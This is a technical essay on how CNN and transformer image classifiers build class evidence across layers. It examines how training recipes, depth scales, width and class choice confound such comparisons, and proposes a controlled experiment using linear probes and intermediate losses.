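ResNet-50's accuracy depends on how it is trained. It reaches 75.3% with the original ResNet recipe and 78.4% with the recipe developed for DeiT, which is 1.4 points below DeiT-S. A different 300-epoch recipe from Wightman and colleagues brings it level with DeiT-S at 79.8%, and their longest recipe, with 600 epochs, brings it to 80.4%. Repeating the 300-epoch training with 100 random seeds gave a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so chance can't explain differences of this size. It could explain some of the smallest steps between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, such as the 0.06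 points from layer normalisation.

Some training techniques don't transfer between designs. Liu and colleagues trained the final ConvNeXts with a running average of the weights, which reduced overfitting in the larger models. They switched the averaging off for the step-by-step comparison because it severely harmed networks with batch normalisation. Identical settings would therefore have put one design or the other at a disadvantage.

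Stochastic depth, another training difference, could change the depth profile directly. It skips residual blocks at random during training, which should make the network rely less on any one of them. ConvNeXt-T was trained with a skipping rate of 0.1 and ConvNeXt-B with a rate of 0.5, whereas the original ResNet-50 recipe skipped no blocks. This would tend to make ConvNeXt look more gradual, although the original ResNet could have been trained the same way.

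Label smoothing changes the size of the margin. With a smoothing of 0.1 over 1,000 classes, the target probability is 0.9001 for the right class and 0.0001 for each other class. The loss on an ordinary picture is then lowest at a margin of

ln(0.9001 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.1.

A rise of 3 in the margin at one block is a third of the ideal final margin for a network trained with smoothing. Training without smoothing has no ideal final margin, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. Comparing shares of each network's own final margin is therefore safer than comparing raw margins.

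Using 50 versions of ResNet-50, Gavrikov and colleagues showed that training can change which layers a network depends on. Researchers comparing architectures should therefore put equal effort into tuning the training recipe for each design. They should also measure one design under several recipes to see how much training alone changes the profile across layers.

### How networks combine parts of the picture

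Training can move a network from one behavioural group to another. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Mingqi Jiang and colleagues divided each picture into a 7 × 7 grid and blurred all but a few patches. They searched for the smallest sets of visible patches that kept at least 90% of the probability the network gave its predicted class on the full picture, and called these sets minimal sufficient explanations. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original probability.

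A high count means the network combines evidence from many patches, and losing one only lowers its confidence. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour compositional. They call a network disjunctive if it needs only a few patches at a time but can use any of several sets. The table gives averages over 5,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Network | Explanations per picture | Patches in each | Smaller sets that keep half the probability |
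|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50, older recipe | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, a newer recipe | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256, a distilled transformer | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

In the last column, ConvNeXt groups with the ordinary transformers, and the distilled transformers group with VGG-19 and the ResNets. Distillation from a convolutional network reduced DeiT-S's count by about four fifths. When Jiang and colleagues trained both versions of DeiT-S from three random seeds, the average count was about 3,700 without distillation and 430 with it, so the difference is not due to chance in one training run. Whether a network is a transformer evidently doesn't determine how it combines evidence.

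Some of the difference between networks comes from the size of their explanations. A set of eight patches has 256 subsets and a set of six has 64, so larger explanations raise the counts for Swin-T and DeiT-S. Size can't easily explain ConvNeXt's result, because ConvNeXt's explanations are smaller on average than those of the older ResNet-50.

To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues altered ConvNeXt-T and retrained it. Replacing its 7 × 7 convolutions with 3 × 3 ones cut the count from 5,360 to 3,090. Also replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation cut it to 673. Similar changes to Swin-T had similar effects. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, using its values across many pictures, whereas layer normalisation rescales the channels together for each picture. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few large channels dominate the prediction,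 and they found this pattern in the last blocks of their networks.

The same change of normalisation altered accuracy by only 0.06 points on Liu and colleagues' path. A component can therefore strongly affect how a network uses evidence while hardly affecting its accuracy, so accuracy is a poor measure of the architectural differences that might matter for the conjecture.

The counts depend on how the experiment hides patches. Filling them with uniform grey instead of blurring them reduced ConvNeXt-T's count from 5,360 to 769 and ResNet-50's from 297 to 234, so ConvNeXt-T's count was about three times ResNet-50's instead of 18 times. How the networks group also depends on the test. When Jiang and colleagues showed one network the regions that another relied on most, the ConvNeXt variants formed a cluster separate from both the transformers and the other convolutional networks.

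### Important features become readable earlier

Even within one training run, the depth at which useful information appears can change. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Thomas Fel and colleagues followed a single ResNet-50 through 90 epochs to a final accuracy of 78.9%. They extracted 10,000 features, each a direction in the representation just before the head, and measured how early a linear probe could read each one:

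K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_l.

I_l is the information about the feature that a linear probe can extract from layer l, and n is the number of layers. In a four-layer network, a feature that the probe can read fully from every layer (1, 1, 1, 1) has a complexity K of 0, and one that it can read only from the last layer (0, 0, 0, 1) has a K of 0.75. Colours and simple lines had low complexity, and whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex features.

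Fel and colleagues also measured importance, the average size of a feature's contribution to the class logit. After the first epoch, the important features were not especially simple, but by the end of training the network relied more on simple features. Among the top 1% of features by importance, average complexity fell during training, which means linear probes could read these features at earlier layers.

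Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of features at each epoch, so the top 1% was not the same group throughout. The average could fall because some features became readable earlier, or because the network gave more weight to features that were readable early all along. In both cases, the final decision would rest more on information available in early layers. The measure also assumes that each layer makes features as easy as possible to read linearly, which they say is clearly false early in training. Some of the apparent simplification might therefore reflect a change in the form of the information.

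If the trend continues beyond 90 epochs, longer training would make a network's decision appear to form in earlier layers. That would favour ConvNeXt and DeiT, which were trained for 300 epochs, over a ResNet-50 trained for its original 90. Fel and colleagues studied only one network and one training schedule, so the size of this effect is unknown. Measuring every network at several points during training would show whether its profile had stopped changing.

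### Where a layer sits in the network

Suppose that a fox becomes recognisable at the end of the second stage in both ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T. The relative depth of that point depends on the scale used to measure it. The computation figures here are calculated from the layer sizes that Liu and colleagues list.

| End of stage 2 | By blocks | By computation | By stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7 of 16, or 44% | 44% | 2 of 4, or 50% |
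| ConvNeXt-T | 6 of 18, or 33% | 34% | 2 of 4, or 50% |

If we count by blocks, ConvNeXt seems to recognise the fox earlier, which favours the conjecture, but if we count by stages, the two networks tie. Counting by stages treats ConvNeXt's nine-block third stage as a single step, though, so it can make gradual progress look abrupt.

Counting blocks and measuring computation give similar positions here because most blocks within each network need similar amounts of computation. The two scales differ in VGG-16, where the last convolution is layer 13 of 16. That is 81% of the way through by layer count but 99% by computation, because the three dense layers need relatively few operations. On the computation scale, any class evidence that forms in those dense layers would seem to appear in the last hundredth of the network. This makes VGG look like an extreme case of late consolidation, which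 again favours the conjecture.

An investigator should plot every profile against depth measured in blocks, in computation and, where the network has them, in stages, and rely only on differences that appear on every scale used.

### Width, resolution and reach

After averaging over positions, a probe receives 96 numbers from ConvNeXt-T's first stage, 256 from ResNet-50's and 768 from any block of a ViT-B/16. More inputs can help a probe separate the classes. This makes the ViT's decision seem to form earlier than either convolutional network's, which favours the conjecture, but it also makes ConvNeXt's seem to form later than ResNet-50's, which counts against it. Raghu and colleagues found little benefit from giving early ResNet probes more inputs, though their small training set may have hidden some of the benefit. Projecting each layer onto 96 random directions before fitting the probes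 would give them all the same number of inputs.

Spatial resolution affects experiments that alter part of a representation. In the first stages of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a fox that fills a tenth of the picture covers about 314 of 3,136 positions. In their last stages it covers about five of 49. Changing five positions would disturb almost none of the fox in the first stage and all of it in the last, so the decision would appear to form late. A ViT-B/16 keeps a 14 × 14 grid throughout, so it doesn't have this bias and would seem more gradual by comparison. Altering the same fraction of the picture at every depth fixes this.

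Networks with the same grid can still differ in receptive field, the area of the picture that each position can draw on. Based on the layer sizes, the receptive field at the end of the second stage is at most 91 pixels wide in ResNet-50 and 224 in ConvNeXt-T, the full width of the input. ConvNeXt, like the ViT, can therefore combine distant parts of the fox earlier than ResNet-50 can. This favours the conjecture whenever a class depends on such combinations, though in practice a position may use much less than its maximum.

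A wider receptive field is part of the architecture, so it could be a real cause of earlier decisions rather than a measurement error. The version of ConvNeXt-T with 3 × 3 convolutions has a receptive field at most 80 pixels wide at the same point and still reaches 81.3% accuracy. Comparing it with the standard version would show how much of any early advantage comes from the wider receptive field.

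Liu and colleagues also built ConvNeXts without stages, which removes several of these differences. The base version has a 14 × 14 grid and 768 channels throughout, like ViT-B/16. It reaches 82.0% accuracy with 16.9 GFLOPs, compared with 81.8% and 17.6 GFLOPs for the ViT. It has 18 blocks instead of 12, so the depth scale still matters. ConvNeXt blocks can match a transformer without stages, so stages don't separate basic designs from advanced ones.

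### The representation the head uses

A ViT's patch tokens can hold class evidence before its CLS token does. Reading only the CLS token therefore makes the ViT appear to form its decision later than a pooled convolutional network, which biases the comparison against the conjecture. Reading only the patch tokens can miss the final transfer of evidence to the CLS token and make the ViT appear to finish earlier than it does.

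Recording both kinds of token would partly solve the problem, but a ViT trained to use global average pooling, as the convolutional networks do, would give a cleaner comparison.

### Accuracy and the choice of classes

If two networks make the same relative progress at every depth, the more accurate one still reaches any fixed accuracy, such as 40%, at a shallower depth. Newer networks are usually more accurate, so fixed thresholds favour the conjecture.

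Dividing each profile by its final value removes this advantage but can introduce the opposite bias. The extra pictures that the better network classifies correctly are probably harder, and decisions on hard pictures tend to settle in later layers. Including these pictures would therefore make the better network's decisions look later on average. A better comparison uses networks with equal final accuracy and only pictures that all of them classify correctly.

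Published models already allow such a match across three families:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 300-epoch recipe of Wightman and colleagues | 26 | 4.1 | 79.8 |
| ConvNeXt-S without stages | 22 | 4.3 | 79.7 |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 4.6 | 79.8 |

Networks matched on size and accuracy still differ in their training recipes and heads, but size and accuracy could explain little of a large difference between their profiles. Because the networks are about equally accurate, comparing them can test only whether newer designs decide differently, not whether more accurate networks do.

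The choice of classes can shift a profile just as much. Broad groups are easier to separate than similar species, so testing on broad classes tends to make any network's decisions seem to form at earlier layers than testing on ImageNet's 1,000 narrow ones. If one study tests a ViT on ten broad classes and another tests a ResNet on all 1,000, the ViT gains an advantage unrelated to its design. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes but 0.1% on 1,000.

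Even on the same pictures, broad labels give an advantage to networks that sort the pictures into groups early, and narrow labels to networks that distinguish similar species early. A comparison should therefore test every network on the same pictures with both broad and narrow labels, and correct the scores for guessing.

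## A test that could decide the claim

Published studies usually vary architecture, training recipe and size together, so a difference between two depth profiles could come from any of them. The four main models that Mahaut and Baroni compared, for example, differ in size and training objective as well as architecture. A decisive test would vary these factors separately. It would also deliberately make some networks build their decisions more gradually, to see whether that makes them stronger. Most parts of the design proposed below have precedents, but no published study seems to have combined them.

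### Decisions to make before looking at results

In *When Do Models Actually Decide?*, the mean decision layer of ResNet-101 is earlier than that of ResNet-50 at k = 1, later at k = 2 and k = 3, and earlier again at k = 4. An investigator who chose k after seeing these numbers could report either order. Other choices leave the same freedom. Three measures, two depth scales and two ways of summarising a profile make twelve possible analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be

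1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

The analyses overlap, so the real figure is lower, but probably still well above 5%. The investigator should therefore publish the hypothesis, the ordering of the models and the primary measure before training anything.

The ordering is the hardest of these to settle, because transformers and convolutional networks have no natural rank. The path from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T does provide an order. Liu and colleagues got from one to the other through twelve architectural changes, so each network along the path can be ranked by how many changes it includes, from 0 to 12. The main hypothesis is that, at equal size and with the same training recipe, networks with more of these changes form their decisions earlier and more evenly. A second planned comparison orders VGG, ResNet, ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt by date.

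The margin of a linear probe is the best candidate for the primary measure, because it works at every depth of every architecture, including VGG-16. Let m(d) be the average margin at relative depth d in the trained network, and m₀(d) the same average in an untrained copy. The share of the class evidence present at depth d is then

s(d) = [m(d) − m₀(d)] / [m(1) − m₀(1)].

Suppose the margin halfway through is −2 in the trained network and −5 in the untrained one, a difference of 3. If the margins at the end are 4 and −5, the difference is 9, so a third of the evidence is present halfway through.

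Two numbers summarise the curve. The first is the depth from which s stays above one half, and the second is the largest rise in s over any quarter of the network. Even progress gives 0.5 and 0.25, while a jump in the last block gives nearly 1 for both. If the conjecture is true, both numbers should be lower in more advanced networks. The investigator should state the smallest decrease that would count as support, such as 0.1 for each number, so that a real but trivial difference doesn't pass as confirmation.

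### Which networks to train

The grid crosses the five families with three recipes, two sizes and three training seeds, which makes 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 90 training runs. The first recipe is the original 90-epoch recipe for ResNets, the second is a modern 300-epoch recipe that all designs share, and the third is a modern recipe tuned separately for each design. The sizes could be about 4 and 8 GFLOPs, with VGG narrowed to fit. Every network uses global average pooling before its head, so that the evidence has to end up in the same kind of place.

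Training the eleven networks between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T with three seeds each under the shared recipe adds 33 runs and shows which design changes alter the profile. But Liu and colleagues made the changes in a fixed order, so the effect of 7 × 7 convolutions, for example, is known only in a network that already has the six earlier changes. Another twenty networks could each include a random selection of the twelve changes, with the number of changes spread evenly from none to all. Some combinations would need wider or narrower layers to keep computation equal, and a few might not train well.

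Public collections of trained models cover only parts of this plan. The fifty ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and colleagues assembled differ in training recipe but share one architecture and size. They chose ResNet-50 partly because so many trained versions were available, and other architectures have far fewer. PyTorch and MMClassification offer many architectures and sizes, but usually with one or two recipes each and a single training run per recipe. Wightman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with 100 seeds, more than enough for one cell of the grid. These collections are useful for a pilot study, but the main comparison needs newly trained models.

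The test requires a moderate amount of computation. A 300-epoch run at ResNet-50's size takes about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, or roughly a day on a graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. All 143 runs would take about 200 processor-days, or under a month on eight processors.

### Three measurements on the same pictures

Probes need pictures that the network did not train on, because a network may separate its own training pictures unusually well. *When Do Models Actually Decide?* took these pictures from the ImageNet validation set, which left 35 per class for training the probes. A study that trains its own networks can instead withhold 100 training pictures per class from every network, which removes about 8% of the training data. This leaves all 50,000 validation pictures for testing.

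The investigator should train each probe until its loss stops falling and then rescale its logits so that its probabilities match its accuracy. An undertrained probe would otherwise understate the margin. All probes should have the same number of inputs.

The second measure is each block's direct contribution to the margin. Balasubramanian and colleagues used a similar measure on transformers, but there is no simple way to split the margin by block in VGG, or before the last stage of ResNet or ConvNeXt. The most informative comparison for this measure is between a ViT and the ConvNeXt without stages that Liu and colleagues built, because both can be split from the first block to the last. Including that ConvNeXt adds a few more runs to the total.

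To test causal dependence, the investigator uses the narrow swap between two classes, such as red fox and kit fox, with random directions as the control. Yıldırım's swaps and those of Huang and Chang are partial precedents. The test should include many pairs of classes, some similar and some as different as a fox and a teapot, and each swap should cover the same fraction of the picture at every depth.

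Resetting layers is a useful check, but it needs many repeats. Gavrikov and colleagues drew new random weights three times per layer, and the standard error of criticality reached 45% for a few layers of some networks. With an error that large, a layer may look highly critical in one draw and dispensable in the next.

The investigator runs all three measurements on the same pictures, plots them against depth in blocks and in computation, and repeats them on an untrained copy of each network. One planned analysis includes only pictures that every network classifies correctly. If five networks each had 80% accuracy and made independent errors, they would all be right on 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the pictures (about 16,000). Real networks tend to fail on the same pictures, so more would remain. The remaining pictures are easier than average and will make every network's decision look earlier, so this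 analysis is useful for comparing networks but not for measuring how early they usually decide.

### Why more pictures do not help

Even if more advanced designs had no tendency to be more gradual, three networks would match a predicted order by chance one time in six, because they can be ordered in six ways. Testing them on a million pictures instead of 50,000 would establish their order more precisely but wouldn't change that chance.

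The reason is clear if we separate the sources of variation. Suppose we want to know the typical halfway depth for designs at one level of advancement, and we measure one such design with s training seeds and n pictures. The variance of the estimate is

σ²_design + σ²_seed / s + σ²_picture / n.

The first term covers everything about that design that is unrelated to how advanced it is. In an invented example with three seeds, if the three standard deviations are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.2, the standard error is 0.055 with 100 pictures and 0.051 with 50,000. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from testing only one design, so adding designs would reduce it much more than adding pictures.

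| Independent designs | Possible orders | Chance of the exact predicted order | Pairs that may be out of order at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% | even a perfect order is not enough |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | none |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | one |
| 6 | 720 | 0.1% | two |

The table assumes that the designs are independent, and real ones rarely are. ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 share a plan, and ConvNeXt descends from ResNet and borrows from transformers. If the particular features of n designs have an average correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

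n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five designs with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two. History has produced only a handful of really distinct families of image classifier, so a comparison by date will always be weak, and the one-in-120 figure for five families is optimistic.

The twenty randomly assembled networks help here because their combinations of changes are chosen at random instead of following the history of the designs. With the invented spreads above, five designs spaced evenly from ResNet to ConvNeXt would estimate the total shift in the halfway depth to within about ±0.21 (a 95% interval). The twenty random networks, trained once each, would narrow this to about ±0.08, so only the larger set could rule out a shift of 0.1. Training twenty designs once is also better than training seven designs three times, because retraining the same design does not reduce the first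 term in the variance.

Judging a single change still requires several seeds. To find out whether 7 × 7 convolutions shift the profile of one network, the investigator trains it several times with them and several times without, and treats the training run as the unit of analysis. The result then applies to that network. Jiang and colleagues went further in their study of how networks combine evidence, making similar changes to both ConvNeXt and Swin.

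### Losses at intermediate layers

If more advanced classifiers do build their decisions more gradually, this might be what makes them better, or it might be a by-product of something else that does. An investigator can test this by taking one architecture, making its decisions more gradual, and checking whether its accuracy changes.

The tool for this is more than a decade old. GoogLeNet, the network in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), had small additional classifiers on two intermediate layers. The training loss included their losses with a weight of 0.3, partly to encourage the lower layers to separate the classes. Deeply supervised networks, which *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) describes, attach a classifier to every hidden layer. In both cases, training minimises

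Loss = Loss_final + Σ α_l · Loss_l,

where Loss_l is the error of the classifier at layer l and α_l is its weight. The additional classifiers can be discarded after training, so the finished network has its usual architecture.

In early results, the lower layers did not seem to benefit much. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, found that the additional classifiers did not speed up early training and raised accuracy slightly only near the end. Removing the lower of the two did no harm. They concluded that these classifiers act as regularisers, which reduce overfitting, and that the original idea about low-level features was probably wrong.

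In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) added a classifier to a single intermediate layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and gave its loss the same weight as the final classifier's loss. The final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7%, and it fell more when the added classifier was at an earlier layer. Accuracy fell much less in a DenseNet, where later layers also receive the outputs of earlier ones directly. *Channel selection using Gumbel Softmax* (2018) reports the same contrast between the two designs.

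Huang and colleagues suggest that the early classifier makes nearby layers keep information that helps with immediate classification and discard information that later layers need. In a DenseNet, the later layers can recover that information from still earlier layers. *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (2021) proposes a similar explanation for networks whose parts are each trained on their own classification loss. For example, an early layer trained to identify the animal immediately might keep the orange fur, which separates foxes from most classes, but lose the fine detail around the ears that a later layer would have used to tell a red fox from a kit fox. If this is right, forcing a decision to start early can make the final decision worse.

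In *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with additional classifiers after its second and third stages. Accuracy fell by 1.17 points with simple classifiers and rose by 0.60 points with larger ones built from residual blocks. But the larger classifiers don't necessarily make the network more gradual. They can do the remaining processing themselves, so the layer they are attached to need not represent the class in a form that a linear probe can read. The additional classifiers in the proposed test must therefore be linear.

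Results also differ between networks. In *Elastic Neural Networks for Classification* (2018), intermediate losses improved most networks on the two CIFAR datasets but not ResNet-50, which had the most intermediate outputs. A version of ResNet-50 with fewer intermediate outputs made slightly fewer errors than the original. Testing one architecture with one arrangement of losses therefore can't settle whether gradual decisions help.

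### What early-exit networks already show

Early-exit networks have classifiers at several depths so that they can save computation by classifying easy pictures before the final layer. In *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of training these networks, which comes close to the intervention proposed here. In the first, they trained an ordinary network, froze it and then fitted the intermediate classifiers, so their losses never affected the network. In the second, they trained everything together from the start. In the third, they trained the ordinary network first and then continued with all the losses.

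Each cell in the table gives the accuracy (%) with a quarter of the full computation, averaged over pictures, followed by the accuracy with all of it.

| Network and data | Extra losses never reach the network | Extra losses from the start | Extra losses after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T, ImageNet | 10.2, then 71.6 | 36.4, then 68.4 | 35.9, then 71.2 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet | 10.2, then 78.4 | 50.1, then 76.4 | 49.5, then 78.3 |
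| ViT-T, CIFAR-100 | 28.3, then 64.0 | 40.9, then 66.5 | 41.7, then 70.3 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 52.6, then 73.8 | 62.8, then 74.2 | 62.2, then 75.9 |

On ImageNet, the extra losses made the class much easier to read early in the network but did not improve final accuracy. Accuracy fell by two to three points when the losses were used from the start, and stayed about the same when they were added after ordinary training. The 0.4-point difference for ViT-T in the second case is within the variation across its three runs. These results are fairly strong evidence that early readability by itself doesn't make these vision transformers more accurate.

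On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the extra losses raised ViT-T's accuracy by about six points. But the networks with extra losses also trained for longer. In a related experiment with ResNet-50, Kubaty and colleagues stopped each run once all its classifiers had stopped improving. Ordinary training followed by fitting the classifiers took 523 epochs on average, compared with 1,166 when the extra losses were added after ordinary training and 1,610 when they were used from the start. CIFAR-100 is also small, so anything that reduces overfitting can help. When they fine-tuned a ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-100, the extra losses lowered final accuracy from 90.0% to about 88%. The gain therefore seems to depend on training from scratch, which regularisation explains better than a general benefit of early decisions.

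These experiments changed how early the class was readable, but they didn't measure whether the evidence grew in even steps. An ordinary intermediate loss trains every layer to classify as well as it can, which could make the class readable early but abruptly. Measured accuracy also depends on the size of the intermediate classifiers, even when the network itself doesn't change. On frozen ViT-T features for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, replacing a one-layer classifier with a larger two-layer one raised accuracy at a quarter of the computation from 26.4% to 34.0%.

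### Making a network more gradual

To make the steps even, the investigator could give each layer a target margin in place of the demand to classify as well as possible:

Loss_even = Σ (m_l − (l/L) · m_L)²,

where m_l is the margin at block l and m_L the final margin, which this part of the loss treats as fixed. In a twelve-block network with a final margin of 9, the target is 3 at block 4 and 6 at block 8. A layer that already exceeds its target has nothing to gain from going further. This loss is untested, and early layers may be unable to reach their targets without losing information that later layers need.

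The test would train both a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-T in three ways: with ordinary intermediate losses, with the even-step loss, and with neither. The extra losses could have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, a range that includes the values used for GoogLeNet and by Sun and colleagues. If gradual decisions make a classifier stronger, accuracy should rise with the weight, at least up to a point, and together with the change in the profile.

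Separate classifiers at each layer change what a probe can read, but they may leave the logit lens and the direct contributions mostly unchanged. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) offers a way to change those too. It trains a transformer so that one shared classifier works on the intermediate layers as well as the last, which makes correct predictions settle earlier and greatly raises accuracy at each layer. The test should include a ViT trained this way.

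The test needs two control groups. One trains for the same extra time without the extra losses. The other has equally strong losses at the same layers, but for an irrelevant task, such as predicting the picture's average colour. If the colour task raises accuracy as much as the class task does, the benefit comes from regularisation.

An equally important experiment is the reverse, training a ConvNeXt's early layers to hide the class from a linear probe. If gradual assembly makes ConvNeXt strong, this should lower its accuracy. Accuracy did fall when Baldock and colleagues produced late consolidation in VGG-16, but their changes to the training could have lowered it in other ways. Hiding the class could also remove features that later layers need for other reasons. A control that hides an equally readable but irrelevant property would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the hiding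 itself.

If the profile becomes more gradual but accuracy only matches the controls, gradualness is probably a by-product of whatever makes advanced networks strong. If accuracy rises above both controls, and falls in the reverse experiment, gradualness is probably one of the causes of their strength. If the profile hardly changes, the intervention has failed and the result isn't evidence for either explanation.

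### What each explanation predicts

The grid can distinguish four explanations for a difference between depth profiles.

| Comparison | Architecture produces it | Recipe produces it | Size produces it | The measure produces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different architectures, same recipe and size | newer designs are earlier and more even | little difference | little difference | difference on one measure or depth scale only |
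| One architecture, different recipes | little difference | clear shift | little difference | shift on one measure only |
| One architecture and recipe, two sizes | little difference | little difference | clear shift | shift by blocks but not by computation |
| Untrained copies, before any correction | no matching difference | no matching difference | no matching difference | much the same difference as after training |
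| Path from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T | shifts at particular changes to the design | shift only where the new recipe replaces the old one | shifts where computation changes | shifts where the number of blocks or channels changes, even without training |

The results may partly match several columns. For example, ConvNeXt might be more gradual than ResNet under a modern training recipe but not under the original one. The conjecture would then need a condition, because the design would matter only with certain training.

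The randomly assembled networks can refute the conjecture, but the intervention can't, because the conjecture is only that advanced networks are more gradual, not that this is why they are strong. If the conjecture is true, both the halfway depth and the largest quarter's rise must fall by at least 0.1 from the ResNet end of the path to the ConvNeXt end, at equal size and with the same training recipe. If the 95% interval for either fall lies entirely below 0.1 on both depth scales, the claim is false as a general rule about more advanced architectures. An interval that includes both zero and 0.1 would mean only that the study had too few designs.
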